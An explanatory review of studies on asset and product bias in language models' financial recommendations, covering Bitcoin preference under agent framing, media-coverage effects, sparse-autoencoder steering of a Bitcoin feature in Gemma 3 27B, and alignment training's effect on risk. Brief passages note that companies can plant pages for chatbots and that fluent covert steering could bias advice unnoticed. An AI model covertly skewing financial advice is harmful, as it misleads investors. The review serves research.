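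Bitcoin's overall share stayed between 48.1% and 48.7% at all three temperatures, which makes random sampling an unlikely cause of the preference. The Bitcoin Policy Institute takes this to confirm that the preference is embedded in the models' weights, the numbers a model learns during training. But the system prompt was also identical at all three temperatures, so the comparison cannot show whether the models favor Bitcoin whatever the question or whether the prompt produces the preference.

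The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to sort the answers into seven categories. Unlike a keyword search, it can classify "I would avoid Bitcoin" as an answer against Bitcoin. Claude is an awkward choice of judge because Claude models picked Bitcoin more often than other companies' models did, and the institute reports no check of the labels against human readers. However, the questions mostly ask for a single named asset, which leaves little room for interpretation, so a lenient judge is unlikely to have produced a figure as high as 79.1%.

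### The same assets for eight purposes

In *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, Wenbin Wu of the University of Cambridge tested more directly the effect of the question's purpose, or frame. In May and June 2026, nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.3, ranked the same eight assets for eight purposes. The assets were US dollar cash, a bank deposit, a US Treasury bill (a short-term loan to the US government), gold, Bitcoin, Ether, an S&P 500 index fund and residential property. Each model ranked them ten times per purpose, with the list in random order.

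Rank 1 is the best place and 8 the worst, so an asset ranked at random would average 4.5.

| Frame | Bitcoin's mean rank | Bitcoin in the top three | Bitcoin above the Treasury bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous economic agent | 1.20 | 100% | 100% |
| Crisis or capital controls | 1.51 | 97% | 97% |
| Investment return | 3.02 | 77% | 89% |
| Portfolio diversifier | 3.10 | 66% | 69% |
| Medium of exchange | 3.57 | 58% | 90% |
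| Reliable money | 5.01 | 9% | 10% |
| Store of value | 5.38 | 25% | 19% |
| Reserve asset | 6.11 | 2% | 1% |

Under the agent frame, Bitcoin never ranked below third. To average 1.20, it must have come first in 80 to 90% of the answers, so Wu found about as strong a preference for Bitcoin as the institute had. Without the agent role, Bitcoin stayed near the top in a crisis, but it ranked in the lower half of the list as reliable money, as a store of value and as a reserve asset. The institute's strongest result was about savings, yet without the agent role Bitcoin's mean rank as a store of value in Wu's test was only 5.38. The two studies used different models and answer formats, but the agent role and the wording around it probably account for a large part of the institute's 79.1%.

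Bitcoin's rank can reasonably change with the wording of the question. Someone facing capital controls, which are government limits on moving money abroad, has a good reason to want an asset that no bank can withhold. Bitcoin is also a better medium of exchange than a Treasury bill, which people rarely use for payments. The list contains no stablecoin, so Wu's ranking doesn't test whether models would still prefer stablecoins for payments when they aren't given the agent role.

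Each row in the table is based on about 90 answers from only nine models, with randomness set as low as possible. As Wu acknowledges, the repeats therefore mostly show the effect of list order. They add little independent evidence, as in the institute's study.

Bitcoin's rank also depends on the other assets on the list. In a separate test of 11 models, Wu replaced the index fund and the property with PayPal and Alipay balances, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean rank for Bitcoin as reliable money went from 5.1 to 7.0. When asked which asset was best to hold for ten years, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 put Bitcoin first every time. Across all 11 models, Bitcoin's mean rank was 6.8 as reliable money and 3.1 as a ten-year holding.

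The change in the available options probably helps explain the ten-year result. With shares and property removed, gold and the two coins were the only assets left with much chance of growing. When the models had to choose between Bitcoin and a Treasury bill as money, none of the 11 picked Bitcoin in any of five attempts.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' preferences in economic trade-offs more generally also changed with how the researchers presented the options. Wu therefore uses "preference" only for a tendency to choose something given a particular framing and list of options. Product bias, by contrast, has to persist across different requests. By that standard, the rankings are evidence against a general bias toward Bitcoin in these nine models, though they show a consistent preference for it in agent and crisis questions.

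### Bitcoin's name and its description

A model might rank Bitcoin low as money because of associations with the name or because of Bitcoin's properties. To separate the two, Wu gave the models a description of each asset based on eight yes-or-no properties. Wu described Bitcoin as scarce and decentralised, but not legal tender, and without government backing, a long history or interest payments. The Treasury bill's description included government backing, a long history, high liquidity (it is easy to sell quickly) and interest payments.

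Wu then swapped the descriptions of Bitcoin and the Treasury bill, so that "Bitcoin" was government-backed and the "Treasury bill" was decentralised. Other versions replaced all the names with numbers or gave Bitcoin's description to an invented asset called "Bitstone". In every version, the models ranked the assets by how reliable they were as money. The table gives the average of the nine models' mean ranks. For the numbered labels, it combines the versions with the original and swapped descriptions.

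| Label | With Bitcoin's description | With the Treasury bill's description |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| US Treasury bill | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| A number | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Bitstone | 5.5 | not tested |

An asset given Bitcoin's description ranks around fifth whatever its name. A Treasury bill drops two places when given that description, and the unknown Bitstone ranks only slightly below Bitcoin. Wu concludes that the models' rankings depend on the described properties and little on the name.

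The right-hand column complicates this conclusion. An asset with the Treasury bill's description has an average rank of 3.2 when labeled with a number or its own name, but 4.5, more than one place lower, when labeled "Bitcoin". For comparison, the models ranked a bank deposit and a Treasury bill with identical descriptions only about 0.2 places apart when both were labeled with numbers.

A few models account for most of this gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the government-backed "Bitcoin" at 3.0, slightly better than when the same description was labeled with a number. Gemma 3 27B, Google's downloadable model, ranked it at 7.6, compared with 3.1 when it was labeled with a number. Gemma had presumably learned that Bitcoin has no government backing and gave the false description little weight. In Claude Opus 4.7, swapping the descriptions worsened Bitcoin's rank from 2.6 to 4.0. Claude also ranked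 gold first when the descriptions were true, so it may give scarcity more weight than the other models do.

The name "Bitstone" is not perfectly neutral, since it starts like Bitcoin. Even when a number replaces the name, a scarce, decentralised asset with no government backing is easy to recognise as Bitcoin. Wu also swapped only one pair of descriptions, and each description combines several properties, so the test cannot separate the effect of scarcity from that of government backing.

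Wu ran the exchange only for reliability as money, where Bitcoin does badly, so it doesn't explain why Bitcoin does so well when the model plays an agent. If a model in that role also put Bitstone first, the agent's needs would explain the choice. If it put Bitcoin first and Bitstone fifth, Bitcoin's name would have to account for much of the preference.

Nobody seems to have tried the same method on index funds, where it would be more revealing. Vanguard's and Fidelity's S&P 500 funds would have practically identical descriptions, so any consistent difference in rank would have to come from the names.

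### From an agent's money to a person's savings

Wu tested Gemma 3 27B both as an autonomous agent and as an adviser. As an agent, it put Bitcoin in the top three every time. As an adviser dividing a budget among nine assets for each of 324 imagined investors, it gave Bitcoin an average of 8.5%. Half of the investors got 5% or less in Bitcoin, and 44% got none. Gemma gave more Bitcoin to investors who tolerated more risk, as a human adviser probably would.

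Gemma never discussed Bitcoin at any length in ten answers to open-ended requests for advice. This is a small sample, drawn from variants of two prompts, but it fits with how rarely GPT-5.2 mentioned coins to ordinary people.

Of the 108 investors with a low tolerance for risk, 33 got portfolios with more than 15% in crypto assets, a total that appears to include the stablecoin USDC. Bitcoin's average share is below the 11% it would get from an equal split among the nine assets, but these 33 portfolios could still be unsuitable.

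A model's choice for an agent is therefore a poor predictor of what it will recommend to a person. A person has rent, taxes and perhaps a pension to consider, and can use a bank account with deposit insurance. The institute's imagined agent has none of these and is instructed to value censorship resistance.

The agent results are more relevant to companies that let software hold or spend money. As Gizmodo notes, people still control such agents, and whoever writes an agent's instructions may influence which currency it chooses without naming one. A company that wants its agent to keep customers' money in dollars would do better to specify dollars in the instructions than to rely on the model's default.

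Some people ask questions that resemble the agent's. Someone whose bank has frozen withdrawals may want savings that no institution can block. Wu's results with the crisis frame suggest that a model would rank Bitcoin near the top for that person, even if it left Bitcoin out of an ordinary retirement plan. Neither Wu nor the institute tested this with questions written by people in that position.

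## Evidence that media coverage and training text shape the choice

Zhi and colleagues proposed, but did not test, the hypothesis that models are more likely to recall and recommend products that people write about more often or more favourably. Byron Gilliam's explanation for why agents choose Bitcoin is one version of this hypothesis. He says the internet is full of text praising Bitcoin in the same words as the prompt.

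The hypothesis is that, of two funds with the same fee and holdings, a model will more often name the one with more coverage or more favorable coverage. The funds need to be of equal merit because journalists may write about a fund for its low fee, and a model that recommends it may be responding to the fee rather than the coverage. The amount and tone of coverage can also have opposite effects. A coin that collapses gets thousands of articles, which should make a model more likely to recall it but less likely to recommend it.

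Coverage that a model learned in training stays the same until the developer updates the model, whereas search results can change within a day. Companies can also plant pages for chatbots to find.

Nearly all the direct evidence concerns company shares, not funds or coins.

### Daily stock picks from chatbots

In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) asked several chatbots for stock recommendations every day and concluded that the picks depend mainly on how much media attention a company gets. According to a summary on the website Altiorem, data collection began in August 2025 and covered ChatGPT 5.0 and 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. The researchers asked the models either to suggest a portfolio that would beat a market index over one year or to manage an existing portfolio.

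The researchers measured attention by counting news articles. Companies in the AI portfolios averaged 156,800 articles, compared with 16,500 for companies in Compustat, a database of company accounts. Attention was also a major predictor of the recommendations in a fractional logit regression, a method for outcomes between 0 and 1, such as a stock's weight in a portfolio.

The article counts alone are weak evidence because the chosen companies, which had 9.5 times the average news coverage, were also about 15 times as large as the average company. (The summary gives their mean market value as $289.3 million, presumably an error for $289.3 billion.) They therefore got less coverage than average relative to their size. A model that picked the biggest technology companies without using news coverage would produce a similar gap in coverage. The regression is better evidence, but only to the extent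 that it compares companies of similar size.

The portfolios were very concentrated. ChatGPT 5.0 held roughly 20 stocks and kept 18% to 20% of its money in the chipmaker Nvidia. ThinkAdvisor reports that its portfolio became more concentrated as it kept trading. Gemini held a median of 4.5 stocks.

Over six months, the models' picks beat the S&P 500 by 1.75 percentage points. When Carlin and colleagues compared each share with companies of similar size, recent performance and book-to-market ratio, the advantage shrank to 0.64 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. If heavy coverage had led the models to companies that were about to do unusually well, the picks should have beaten similar companies too. But a small amount of skill could easily go undetected over a period as short as six months.

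The request for a portfolio that will beat the market probably explains some of the concentration. An index fund can't beat the index it tracks, so this goal practically rules out the diversified funds that GPT-5.2 recommended to ordinary people. In the researchers' pre-tests, changes in phrasing and tone didn't change the answers, but a different goal might have.

A link between media coverage and a model's picks also doesn't show whether the model learned the names in training or found them in recent news. A comparison of an American and a Chinese model separates these two explanations better.

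### Missing Chinese news

In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 to forecast the share price and earnings per share of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen for the end of 2024, and to write a short description of each company's business. They told both models not to use current online data, so the answers had to come from training.

GPT-4.1 was more optimistic than DeepSeek on all three tasks. Its price forecasts were 2.4 yuan higher on average, about 12.5% of the average actual price, and had larger errors. For 5,844 US companies, the two models' answers did not differ significantly.

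The proposed cause is news that GPT-4.1 never saw. The average company in the sample had 27 articles in Chinese media over the two years to June 2024 and fewer than two in US media. For each company, the researchers calculated

gap = (C − U) ÷ (C + U)

where C is the number of negative articles in Chinese media and U is the number in US media. A company with nine negative articles in China and one in the US has a gap of 0.8. They calculated a second gap for positive articles.

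GPT-4.1's price forecast was about 3 yuan higher than DeepSeek's when nearly all of a company's bad news was in Chinese media, and about 0.7 yuan lower when nearly all of its good news was there. The direction of the bias therefore depended on whether US media had missed good or bad news.

This supports the part of the hypothesis about tone, but not the idea that models simply favour whatever gets the most coverage. GPT-4.1's training text presumably contained very little about most of these companies, yet its assessments of them were too optimistic on average. Every request named the company, so the study doesn't test whether models leave out companies with little coverage when no name is given.

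#### Supplying the news

In the most direct test, Cao and colleagues gave both models summaries of all available Chinese articles about each company. The differences between the models then became statistically indistinguishable from zero on all three tasks. DeepSeek's answers barely changed on average, while GPT-4.1 lowered its price forecasts by about 3.2 yuan.

The published figures for the tone of the descriptions are inconsistent. GPT-4.1's descriptions were more positive than DeepSeek's by 0.11 before the news and 0.01 after it, but the reported change is −0.40, which would have made them much more negative than DeepSeek's. One of the figures is probably a misprint. The price and earnings figures are consistent.

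Cao and colleagues infer that the Chinese news was missing from GPT-4.1's training text, rather than present but poorly learned. They reason that a poorly learned fact would still influence the model's answers alongside the new text, so the gap would only shrink. This inference seems too strong, because a model that had learned an article poorly might also follow a summary in its prompt instead. Only OpenAI can check what the training text contained.

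The researchers also considered whether alignment training had taught GPT-4.1 to be more positive about anything Chinese. They asked about 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names and found no significant difference between the models, but a modest difference would be hard to detect with so few companies.

Turning on web search reduced GPT-4.1's lead by 78% for prices, 74% for earnings and 44% for tone. Search made up for much of what training had left out, but it worked less well than giving the model the relevant articles. The researchers suggest this is because search returns irrelevant pages along with useful ones. A chatbot that searches the web may still have some of the bias it acquired in training.

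### Stronger opinions about large companies

Two studies from 2025 looked at company size, which tends to correlate with media coverage. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write equally strong arguments for buying and selling stock in each of 427 large US companies. Six other models then read a balanced set of arguments about each company and had to choose "buy" or "sell" ten times per company.

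The researchers scored each company by the absolute difference between the number of "buy" and "sell" answers, divided by ten. For example, eight "buys" and two "sells" give 0.6. If each answer were a coin toss, the average score would be about 0.25. The table shows the average scores for the largest and smallest quarters of the companies.

| Model | Largest companies | Smallest companies |
|---|---|---|
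| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Lee and colleagues describe this as a preference for large companies and attribute it to a "popularity effect", in which more training text about famous companies gives models stronger prior leanings. However, the score ignores the direction of the difference, so eight "sells" and two "buys" also give 0.6. Some models were more one-sided about larger companies, which could mean that they consistently recommended selling some of them. Differences by size were not statistically significant for GPT-4.1 or Mistral.

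All 427 companies had been in the S&P 500 for at least five years, so even the smallest had probably received plenty of coverage. A wider range of companies might have produced larger differences.

In *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models*, Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) showed four of Alibaba's Qwen models pairs drawn from about 150 US companies, with each pair in both orders, and asked which company was the better investment. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to its answer. Confidence rose with a company's market value and number of shares, while profitability had a weaker and less consistent effect.

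The models' confidence also rose with free cash flow, the money a company has left after running costs and investment. The correlation was between 0.50 and 0.57 when the question was about a company's fundamentals. This may reflect company size rather than financial judgment, because large companies usually have more free cash flow. A correlation with profit margins would be better evidence that the models were judging the businesses themselves, because margins don't automatically grow with size.

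Dimino and colleagues suspect that large, visible companies are overrepresented in the training text. They did not measure media coverage, and they say their correlations are descriptive, not causal.

### Extra training on good or bad news

*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) comes closest to directly testing the effect of training text. Zheng gave one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini extra training on 5,287 invented positive financial news stories, and another copy extra training on 4,713 invented negative ones. Both then repeatedly chose between a bond and a stock. The copy trained on positive news chose the stock 59% of the time, and the other chose it 34% of the time.

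The stories had nothing to do with the stock in the experiment, so neither copy had learned any facts about it. A copy trained on positive restaurant reviews chose the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for a copy trained on negative ones, so some of the effect of financial news may be a general shift toward optimism. Zheng varied the tone of the text but not how often it mentioned a product, and there was only one stock to choose, so the result doesn't show that repeating the name Vanguard makes a model recommend it.

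#### Irrelevant pictures

In the main part of the study, Zheng tested eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, without extra training. The bond always paid $3. The stock paid either $10 or −$10, and the model didn't know whether it was a good stock, with a 75% chance of the gain, or a bad one, with a 25% chance. A good stock therefore earns $5 on average and a bad one loses $5. If p is the probability that the stock is good, it beats the bond on average when

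5p − 5(1 − p) > 3

which means that p must be above 80%.

Before each choice, the model received a picture, such as one of a successful marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and described what it brought to mind. Although the instructions described the picture as unrelated to the investment, positive pictures raised the share of stock choices by 16.8 percentage points compared with negative ones. The model's stated probability that the stock was good hardly changed and stayed close to the correct value.

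This result depended on the order of the questions. When Zheng asked for the probability immediately after the picture, the picture affected the probability as well as the choice. The result may therefore reflect the models' sensitivity to whatever they have just described more than a lasting division between beliefs and choices. The pictures affected the GPT-5 models less than the older models.

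The experiment is a reason to test for product bias by asking models for recommendations directly. A model could compare Vanguard's and Fidelity's fees fairly and still name Vanguard almost every time someone asks where to invest.

### Whether this applies to funds and coins

The same mechanism may explain the preference for Vanguard, Bitcoin or Ether, but this is only an inference, because none of these studies counted articles about fund managers or coins and compared the counts with a model's recommendations. Heavy coverage could plausibly explain the preference for Vanguard. The Bitstone test is evidence against a large effect of Bitcoin's name alone, at least when models rank assets by their reliability as money.

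The stock results may also be a poor guide to what people do after using AI. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied customers of a US wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Using the assistant increased their investment in index funds relative to individual shares by 7.6 percentage points. Investors who followed Carlin and colleagues' chatbots would instead have moved into a few famous companies. Baldinger's figure covers index funds as a group, so it doesn't show whether the assistant favoured one manager's funds.

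### Separating coverage from quality

Good products attract coverage, which makes the hypothesis hard to test with existing data. Journalists may write about Vanguard because it is large and cheap, and a model may recommend it for the same reasons. CFA Institute's opinion piece *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026) lists size, sector, trading volume and attention as separate sources of bias, but Nvidia scores highly on all four. A model that favours Nvidia could be responding to any of them.

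The nearly identical S&P 500 funds from different managers offer a partial solution. Some developers publish their models' training text, so researchers could count how often it mentions each fund and compare the counts with the model's recommendations. Differences in fees and holdings would explain very little of any pattern they found, but the managers' sizes and reputations would still differ, and there are too few such funds for a precise estimate.

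Researchers could get a clearer answer from an experiment with two invented fund managers, A and B, whose index funds have the same holdings and fees. They would train one copy of a model on 10,000 articles about A and 1,000 about B, and another copy on the same articles with the names swapped, so that a more appealing name couldn't produce the result. If the manager with more articles received 70% of the recommendations across both copies, the extra coverage would have raised its share 20 percentage points above an even split.

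The researchers could train other copies on equal numbers of articles about each manager, but make more of the articles about A favourable. They could then lower B's fee until the model recommended both equally often. The difference in fees would show how much extra cost the favourable coverage offsets. To test search separately, they could keep the training fixed and vary only the pages in the prompt.

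The model would still know about Vanguard, so an open question might never produce either invented name. The researchers would have to start by asking it to choose between A and B. Extra training also affects a model differently from its original training, so the size of the effect might be different in a commercial chatbot.

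## What has been found inside one model

The studies so far judge a model by its answers. Google lets anyone download Gemma 3 27B, so researchers can also read and change the numbers inside the model while it runs. In the second half of *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, Wu finds a part of Gemma's internal activity that responds almost only to Bitcoin. Turning it up raised Bitcoin's average share of imagined investors' portfolios from 8.47% to 13.69%, and turning it down cut the share to 3.90%.

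### How a sparse autoencoder and steering work

A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which changes it a little. In Gemma 3 27B the list has 5,376 numbers. The model has many more concepts to represent than that, so it spreads each concept, such as Bitcoin, over many numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that researchers train to untangle this list. Let x be the list at one layer. The autoencoder first turns x into a much longer list, a, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

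a = σ(Wx + b)

x ≈ Da + c

Training sets the autoencoder's W, D, b and c without changing the language model. It rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises using many entries of a at once. Because σ also turns low values into zero, most entries are zero for any given text. Each entry, called a feature, ideally matches one recognisable concept. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, compare this to a prism splitting mixed light into colours.

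Each feature has its own column in D, a pattern of numbers called its direction. To steer the model, researchers add that direction, d, to the list while the model is working:

new x = x + s·d

A positive strength s amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The later layers then work from the altered list, while the prompt and learned weights stay the same. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration from 2024, used a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, the steered model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

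### How Wu found feature 11887

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides ready-made sparse autoencoders for every size of Gemma 3. Wu took one with 16,384 features for layer 16 of the 27B model and ran 60 short texts through it. Fifteen were favourable to Bitcoin, and the rest covered other cryptocurrency, traditional finance and non-financial subjects, with 15 each. Wu then ranked the features by Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are:

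Cohen's d = (mean on Bitcoin texts − mean on all other texts) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread within the two groups. Feature 11887 ranked first, with a d of 2.055. It was active on 11 of the 15 Bitcoin texts and averaged zero in each of the other categories.

Two features tied for second place, with a d of 0.544. Each responded to one Bitcoin text and nothing else. Any feature that does this gets the same d, however strong its response, so this search found no strong alternative to feature 11887.

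It responded to all 45 Bitcoin texts in a new set of 95, and weakly to three of the other 50. It responded to criticism of Bitcoin as well as praise, so it seems to represent the topic of Bitcoin rather than a liking for it. The original search could not have distinguished the two, because it compared praise of Bitcoin with texts about other things.

A feature can also have a high d because it responds to a few particular words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used the same measure to pick features that supposedly track reasoning. Depending on the set-up, 45% to 90% of these became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning. Feature 11887 could similarly be detecting the word "Bitcoin".

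### Choices between two assets

Wu had Gemma choose between Bitcoin and each of seven other assets, presenting each pair in both orders. The margin in the table is the log probability of the answer "Bitcoin" minus that of the other asset, averaged over the pairs. The last column shows for how many of five unrelated tasks, such as ranking planets by size, Gemma still produced a usable list.

| Strength | Pairs Bitcoin won | Mean margin | Usable lists on other tasks |
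|---|---|---|---|
| −400 (suppressed) | 0 of 7 | −5.73 | not reported |
| 0 (no steering) | 2 of 7 | −2.31 | not reported |
| 250 | 4 of 7 | +1.20 | 5 of 5 |
| 400 | 7 of 7 | +2.99 | 5 of 5 |
| 600 | 7 of 7 | +5.13 | 3 of 5 |
| 770 | 7 of 7 | +6.14 | 2 of 5 |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the rival asset is initially about ten times as probable as Bitcoin, but at strength 400 Bitcoin is about 20 times as probable as the rival. That strength is close to the feature's average peak of 381 on texts about Bitcoin, so activations of about this size occur naturally.

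The model's preference before steering depends on how one measures it. When Wu used the model's written choice instead of comparing probabilities, the model chose Bitcoin 11 of 14 times without steering and four times with suppression.

#### Leaving out the name

Wu removed the assets' names to test whether the feature does more than make the word "Bitcoin" more likely. The model chose between two assets with labels such as A and B. One was described like Bitcoin, with a fixed supply, high volatility and no government backing. The other was described like a Treasury bill, cash, gold or a bank deposit.

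Without steering, Gemma gave the conventional asset description about 1,700 times the probability of the Bitcoin-like one (a mean margin of −7.45). Steering at strength 400 lowered the ratio to about 365 (a mean margin of −5.90). The margin moved toward the Bitcoin-like asset in all nine versions of the test, but the conventional asset remained more probable in every one.

Wu concludes that the feature works on the concept of Bitcoin and not only the word, but the control results could also mean that amplification just made the model less decisive. When neither description resembled Bitcoin, amplification cut gold's lead over a Treasury bill from 4.17 to 2.85, and cash's lead over a bank deposit from 6.86 to 3.33. Wu treats these as shifts in the opposite direction, since the margins began above zero. But the leading asset did worse under amplification in every pair.

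That reading can't explain the choices between named assets, where Bitcoin went from behind to far ahead. Amplifying random features in the same test would help show whether it explains the choices between unnamed assets, but Wu reports random controls only for named assets and portfolios.

### Where the money in a portfolio moves

The portfolio test is closer to what a user might ask for. Wu steered Gemma while it divided budgets for the 324 imagined investors from the adviser test, who differed in time horizon, inflation, access to banks and investment goal as well as risk tolerance. The model advised each of them once without steering, once at strength 400 and once at −400. Wu's average percentages come to these amounts for a budget of $10,000:

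| | Bitcoin | Other crypto assets | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | $847 | $1,386 | $7,767 |
| Amplified | $1,369 | $992 | $7,639 |
| Suppressed | $390 | $1,229 | $8,381 |

Amplification adds $522 to Bitcoin, and about three-quarters of it comes from the other crypto assets, which appear to be Ether and the stablecoin USDC. Suppression, by contrast, takes $457 from Bitcoin and $157 from the other crypto assets, and the whole $614 goes to conventional assets such as cash, bonds and shares.

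The effect varied a lot between investors. Amplification raised Bitcoin's share for 182 of them, left it unchanged for 128 and lowered it for 14. Suppression lowered it for 162 and left it unchanged for 160, most of whom had no Bitcoin to begin with. The proportion of investors with more than a fifth of their money in Bitcoin rose from 8% to 20% under amplification and fell almost to zero under suppression.

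Some of these changes would matter to a cautious person. Among the 108 investors with a low tolerance for risk, the number with more than 15% in crypto assets rose from 33 to 46 when Wu amplified the feature and fell from 33 to nine when Wu suppressed it. Among the 108 who needed their money within a year, however, amplifying the feature reduced the number with more than 20% in crypto assets from 60 to 42.

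An investor's risk can also rise while the crypto total stays the same. Moving $400 from USDC into Bitcoin, for example, exposes the investor to much larger price swings. The published averages don't show how much of the money came from USDC and how much from Ether.

Amplification had a weaker effect on answers to open-ended requests for advice. Four of ten answers discussed Bitcoin at some length, compared with none before amplification, but no answer made it the first recommendation. Suppression also raised the count from zero to two, so part of the increase under amplification may be chance.

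### Controls, and what happens at high strengths

When Wu added 200 random directions at layer 16 at high strength, more than 80% of them changed Bitcoin's place in a ranking, compared with under 10% at other layers. A change in rank after steering at layer 16 is therefore weak evidence that a feature has anything to do with Bitcoin.

Wu compared feature 11887 with 320 random controls at strength 400 on the choices between named assets. The controls included other features, features with directions of similar size, and directions unrelated to the autoencoder. None had as strong an effect as feature 11887. In the portfolio test, feature 11887 also had a stronger effect than all 50 random features.

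Higher strengths damage the model's other answers. At 770, only two of the five unrelated tasks produced a usable list. The test required at least six lines of output, so it checked the format of the answers but not their accuracy, such as whether the planets were in the right order. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example of too much steering. At a moderate strength, a feature for hair led a model to continue a story with a girl whose hair was a mess, but at a high strength the model wrote the word "hair" over and over.

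### Weak effects in the 12B model

Wu repeated the search in three smaller versions of Gemma 3, whose names give their size in billions of learned weights. Each version had a feature that responded selectively to Bitcoin, but steering with it worked much better in some than in others. The table's last column shows the percentage of 50 random features that had a smaller effect than the Bitcoin feature at strength 150.

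| Model | Change in margin, strength 150 | Change in margin, strength 300 | Random features outdone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +2.37 | +4.47 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.20 | +0.40 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.95 | +2.06 | 80% |
| Gemma 3 1B | +0.95 | +2.61 | 100% |

The Bitcoin feature steered the 12B model's choices little better than a random feature did. A likely reason is that Wu chose features by how they responded to text, which favours features that detect a concept in the input. Arad and colleagues found that in the older Gemma 2 models, such features rarely push the concept into the output. Detectors were common in the early layers, while features that drive the output appeared mostly in the last third of the layers. A different feature might well steer the 12B model's choices.

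The same strength also produces a larger relative change in some models than in others. At a strength of 150, the added direction is about 3.5% as large as the list of numbers it alters in the 27B model, but only 1.4% in the 4B model. Wu did not measure this ratio for the 12B model, so the added direction may have been too small there.

Chen and colleagues found evidence that steering can change other financial choices. When they amplified a risk-aversion feature in Gemma 2 9B, the model shifted smoothly from a risky investment toward a safe one. Prompting it to be more risk-averse caused sudden jumps and disturbed unrelated concepts. A strong enough instruction even made the model pick the less profitable of two equally risky projects, which steering never did. However, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) finds steering somewhat less effective than prompting at bringing a given concept into a model's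 text.

### No separate circuit for money

Wu ran five further tests for a part of Gemma that handles money specifically and found none. In one, the components that drove a choice between two monetary assets also drove choices between products and between environmental options. In another, a component of the 4B model seemed to apply a financial rule, but the result did not hold on new prompts. Gemma appears to use a general mechanism for comparing things, which takes information about the assets as input.

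Wu traced some of that information with a different tool, which replaces parts of the model with approximations that are easier to interpret. In five of six prompts that named neither asset, features for both Bitcoin and gold became active before the answer. Removing one asset's feature made the model less likely to name that asset. This is better evidence of how the model normally produces a name, but Wu did not test whether these features are connected to feature 11887.

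It is unknown whether Gemma uses feature 11887 without steering. A large push can change the model's choice even if that choice doesn't ordinarily depend on the feature. The term "suppression" can mislead, because a strength of −400 doesn't switch the feature off. It adds a push in the opposite direction, even where the feature was already at zero. Wu also found that the effect comes from altering the model's list of numbers directly rather than through the feature itself.

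Chen and colleagues found that Gemma's explanations of its forecasts were an unreliable guide to the features that contributed to those forecasts, so asking the model for its reasons wouldn't settle the question either.

Outside researchers can't repeat Wu's test on models such as Claude or GPT, because steering requires access to a model's internals. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) acknowledge the same limit in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*. Nobody seems to have looked for a Vanguard feature in a model that is open to inspection, either. Wu reports that steered answers remain fluent, so users would have trouble noticing the steering, which matters if a developer ever has a financial reason to favour a product.

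Wu's experiments show that someone with access to Gemma can change its preference for Bitcoin, but they don't show where the preference came from. The steering results would look the same whether the original 8.47% came from articles about Bitcoin, alignment training or both. To trace the origin, researchers need to compare copies of a model from different stages of its training. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) does this for preferences among brands of consumer products such as running shoes and web browsers, using three models whose developers published a copy after each stage.

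## The effect of alignment training and of instructions to be fair

Alignment training could change a model's recommendations by teaching it to refuse questions about investing, prefer safer assets, or name companies that human raters find familiar. There is some evidence for the first two effects. Nobody seems to have tested the third on investment products, although that effect could most directly explain a preference for Vanguard over an equally cheap rival.

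In a common form of alignment training, raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer they choose. The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the chatbot does best when

new odds = old odds × e^(d/β)

where the odds compare two possible answers, d is the difference between their scores and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model names Vanguard 40% of the time and Fidelity 30%, which gives odds of 4 to 3. If raters know little about funds and pick the Vanguard answer in 55% of otherwise equal pairs, d is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. With β at 0.1, the odds rise to about 10 to 1. These numbers are invented and real training may stop well short of the theoretical best, but a slight preference among raters could in principle become a strong one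 in the model.

### One model before and after alignment

In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) compared versions of Mistral 7B, a small downloadable model, before and after extra training on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. They chose it because it had gone through less alignment than ChatGPT. When they asked the original model about its attitude to risk, most of its answers were risk-neutral. After it was trained on all three kinds of example, 98% of its answers were risk-averse.

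The researchers also asked how much of $10 the model would put into an asset with equal chances of doubling the investment or losing it. The fully aligned version invested less than the original, especially when the researchers raised the stakes. This is a weak test of bad judgment, because a sensible investor could refuse a bet that makes no money on average.

In a test closer to real advice, the models chose between an S&P 500 fund and a ten-year US Treasury note. The aligned versions again chose more cautiously, and telling them to love risk did not easily reverse the shift.

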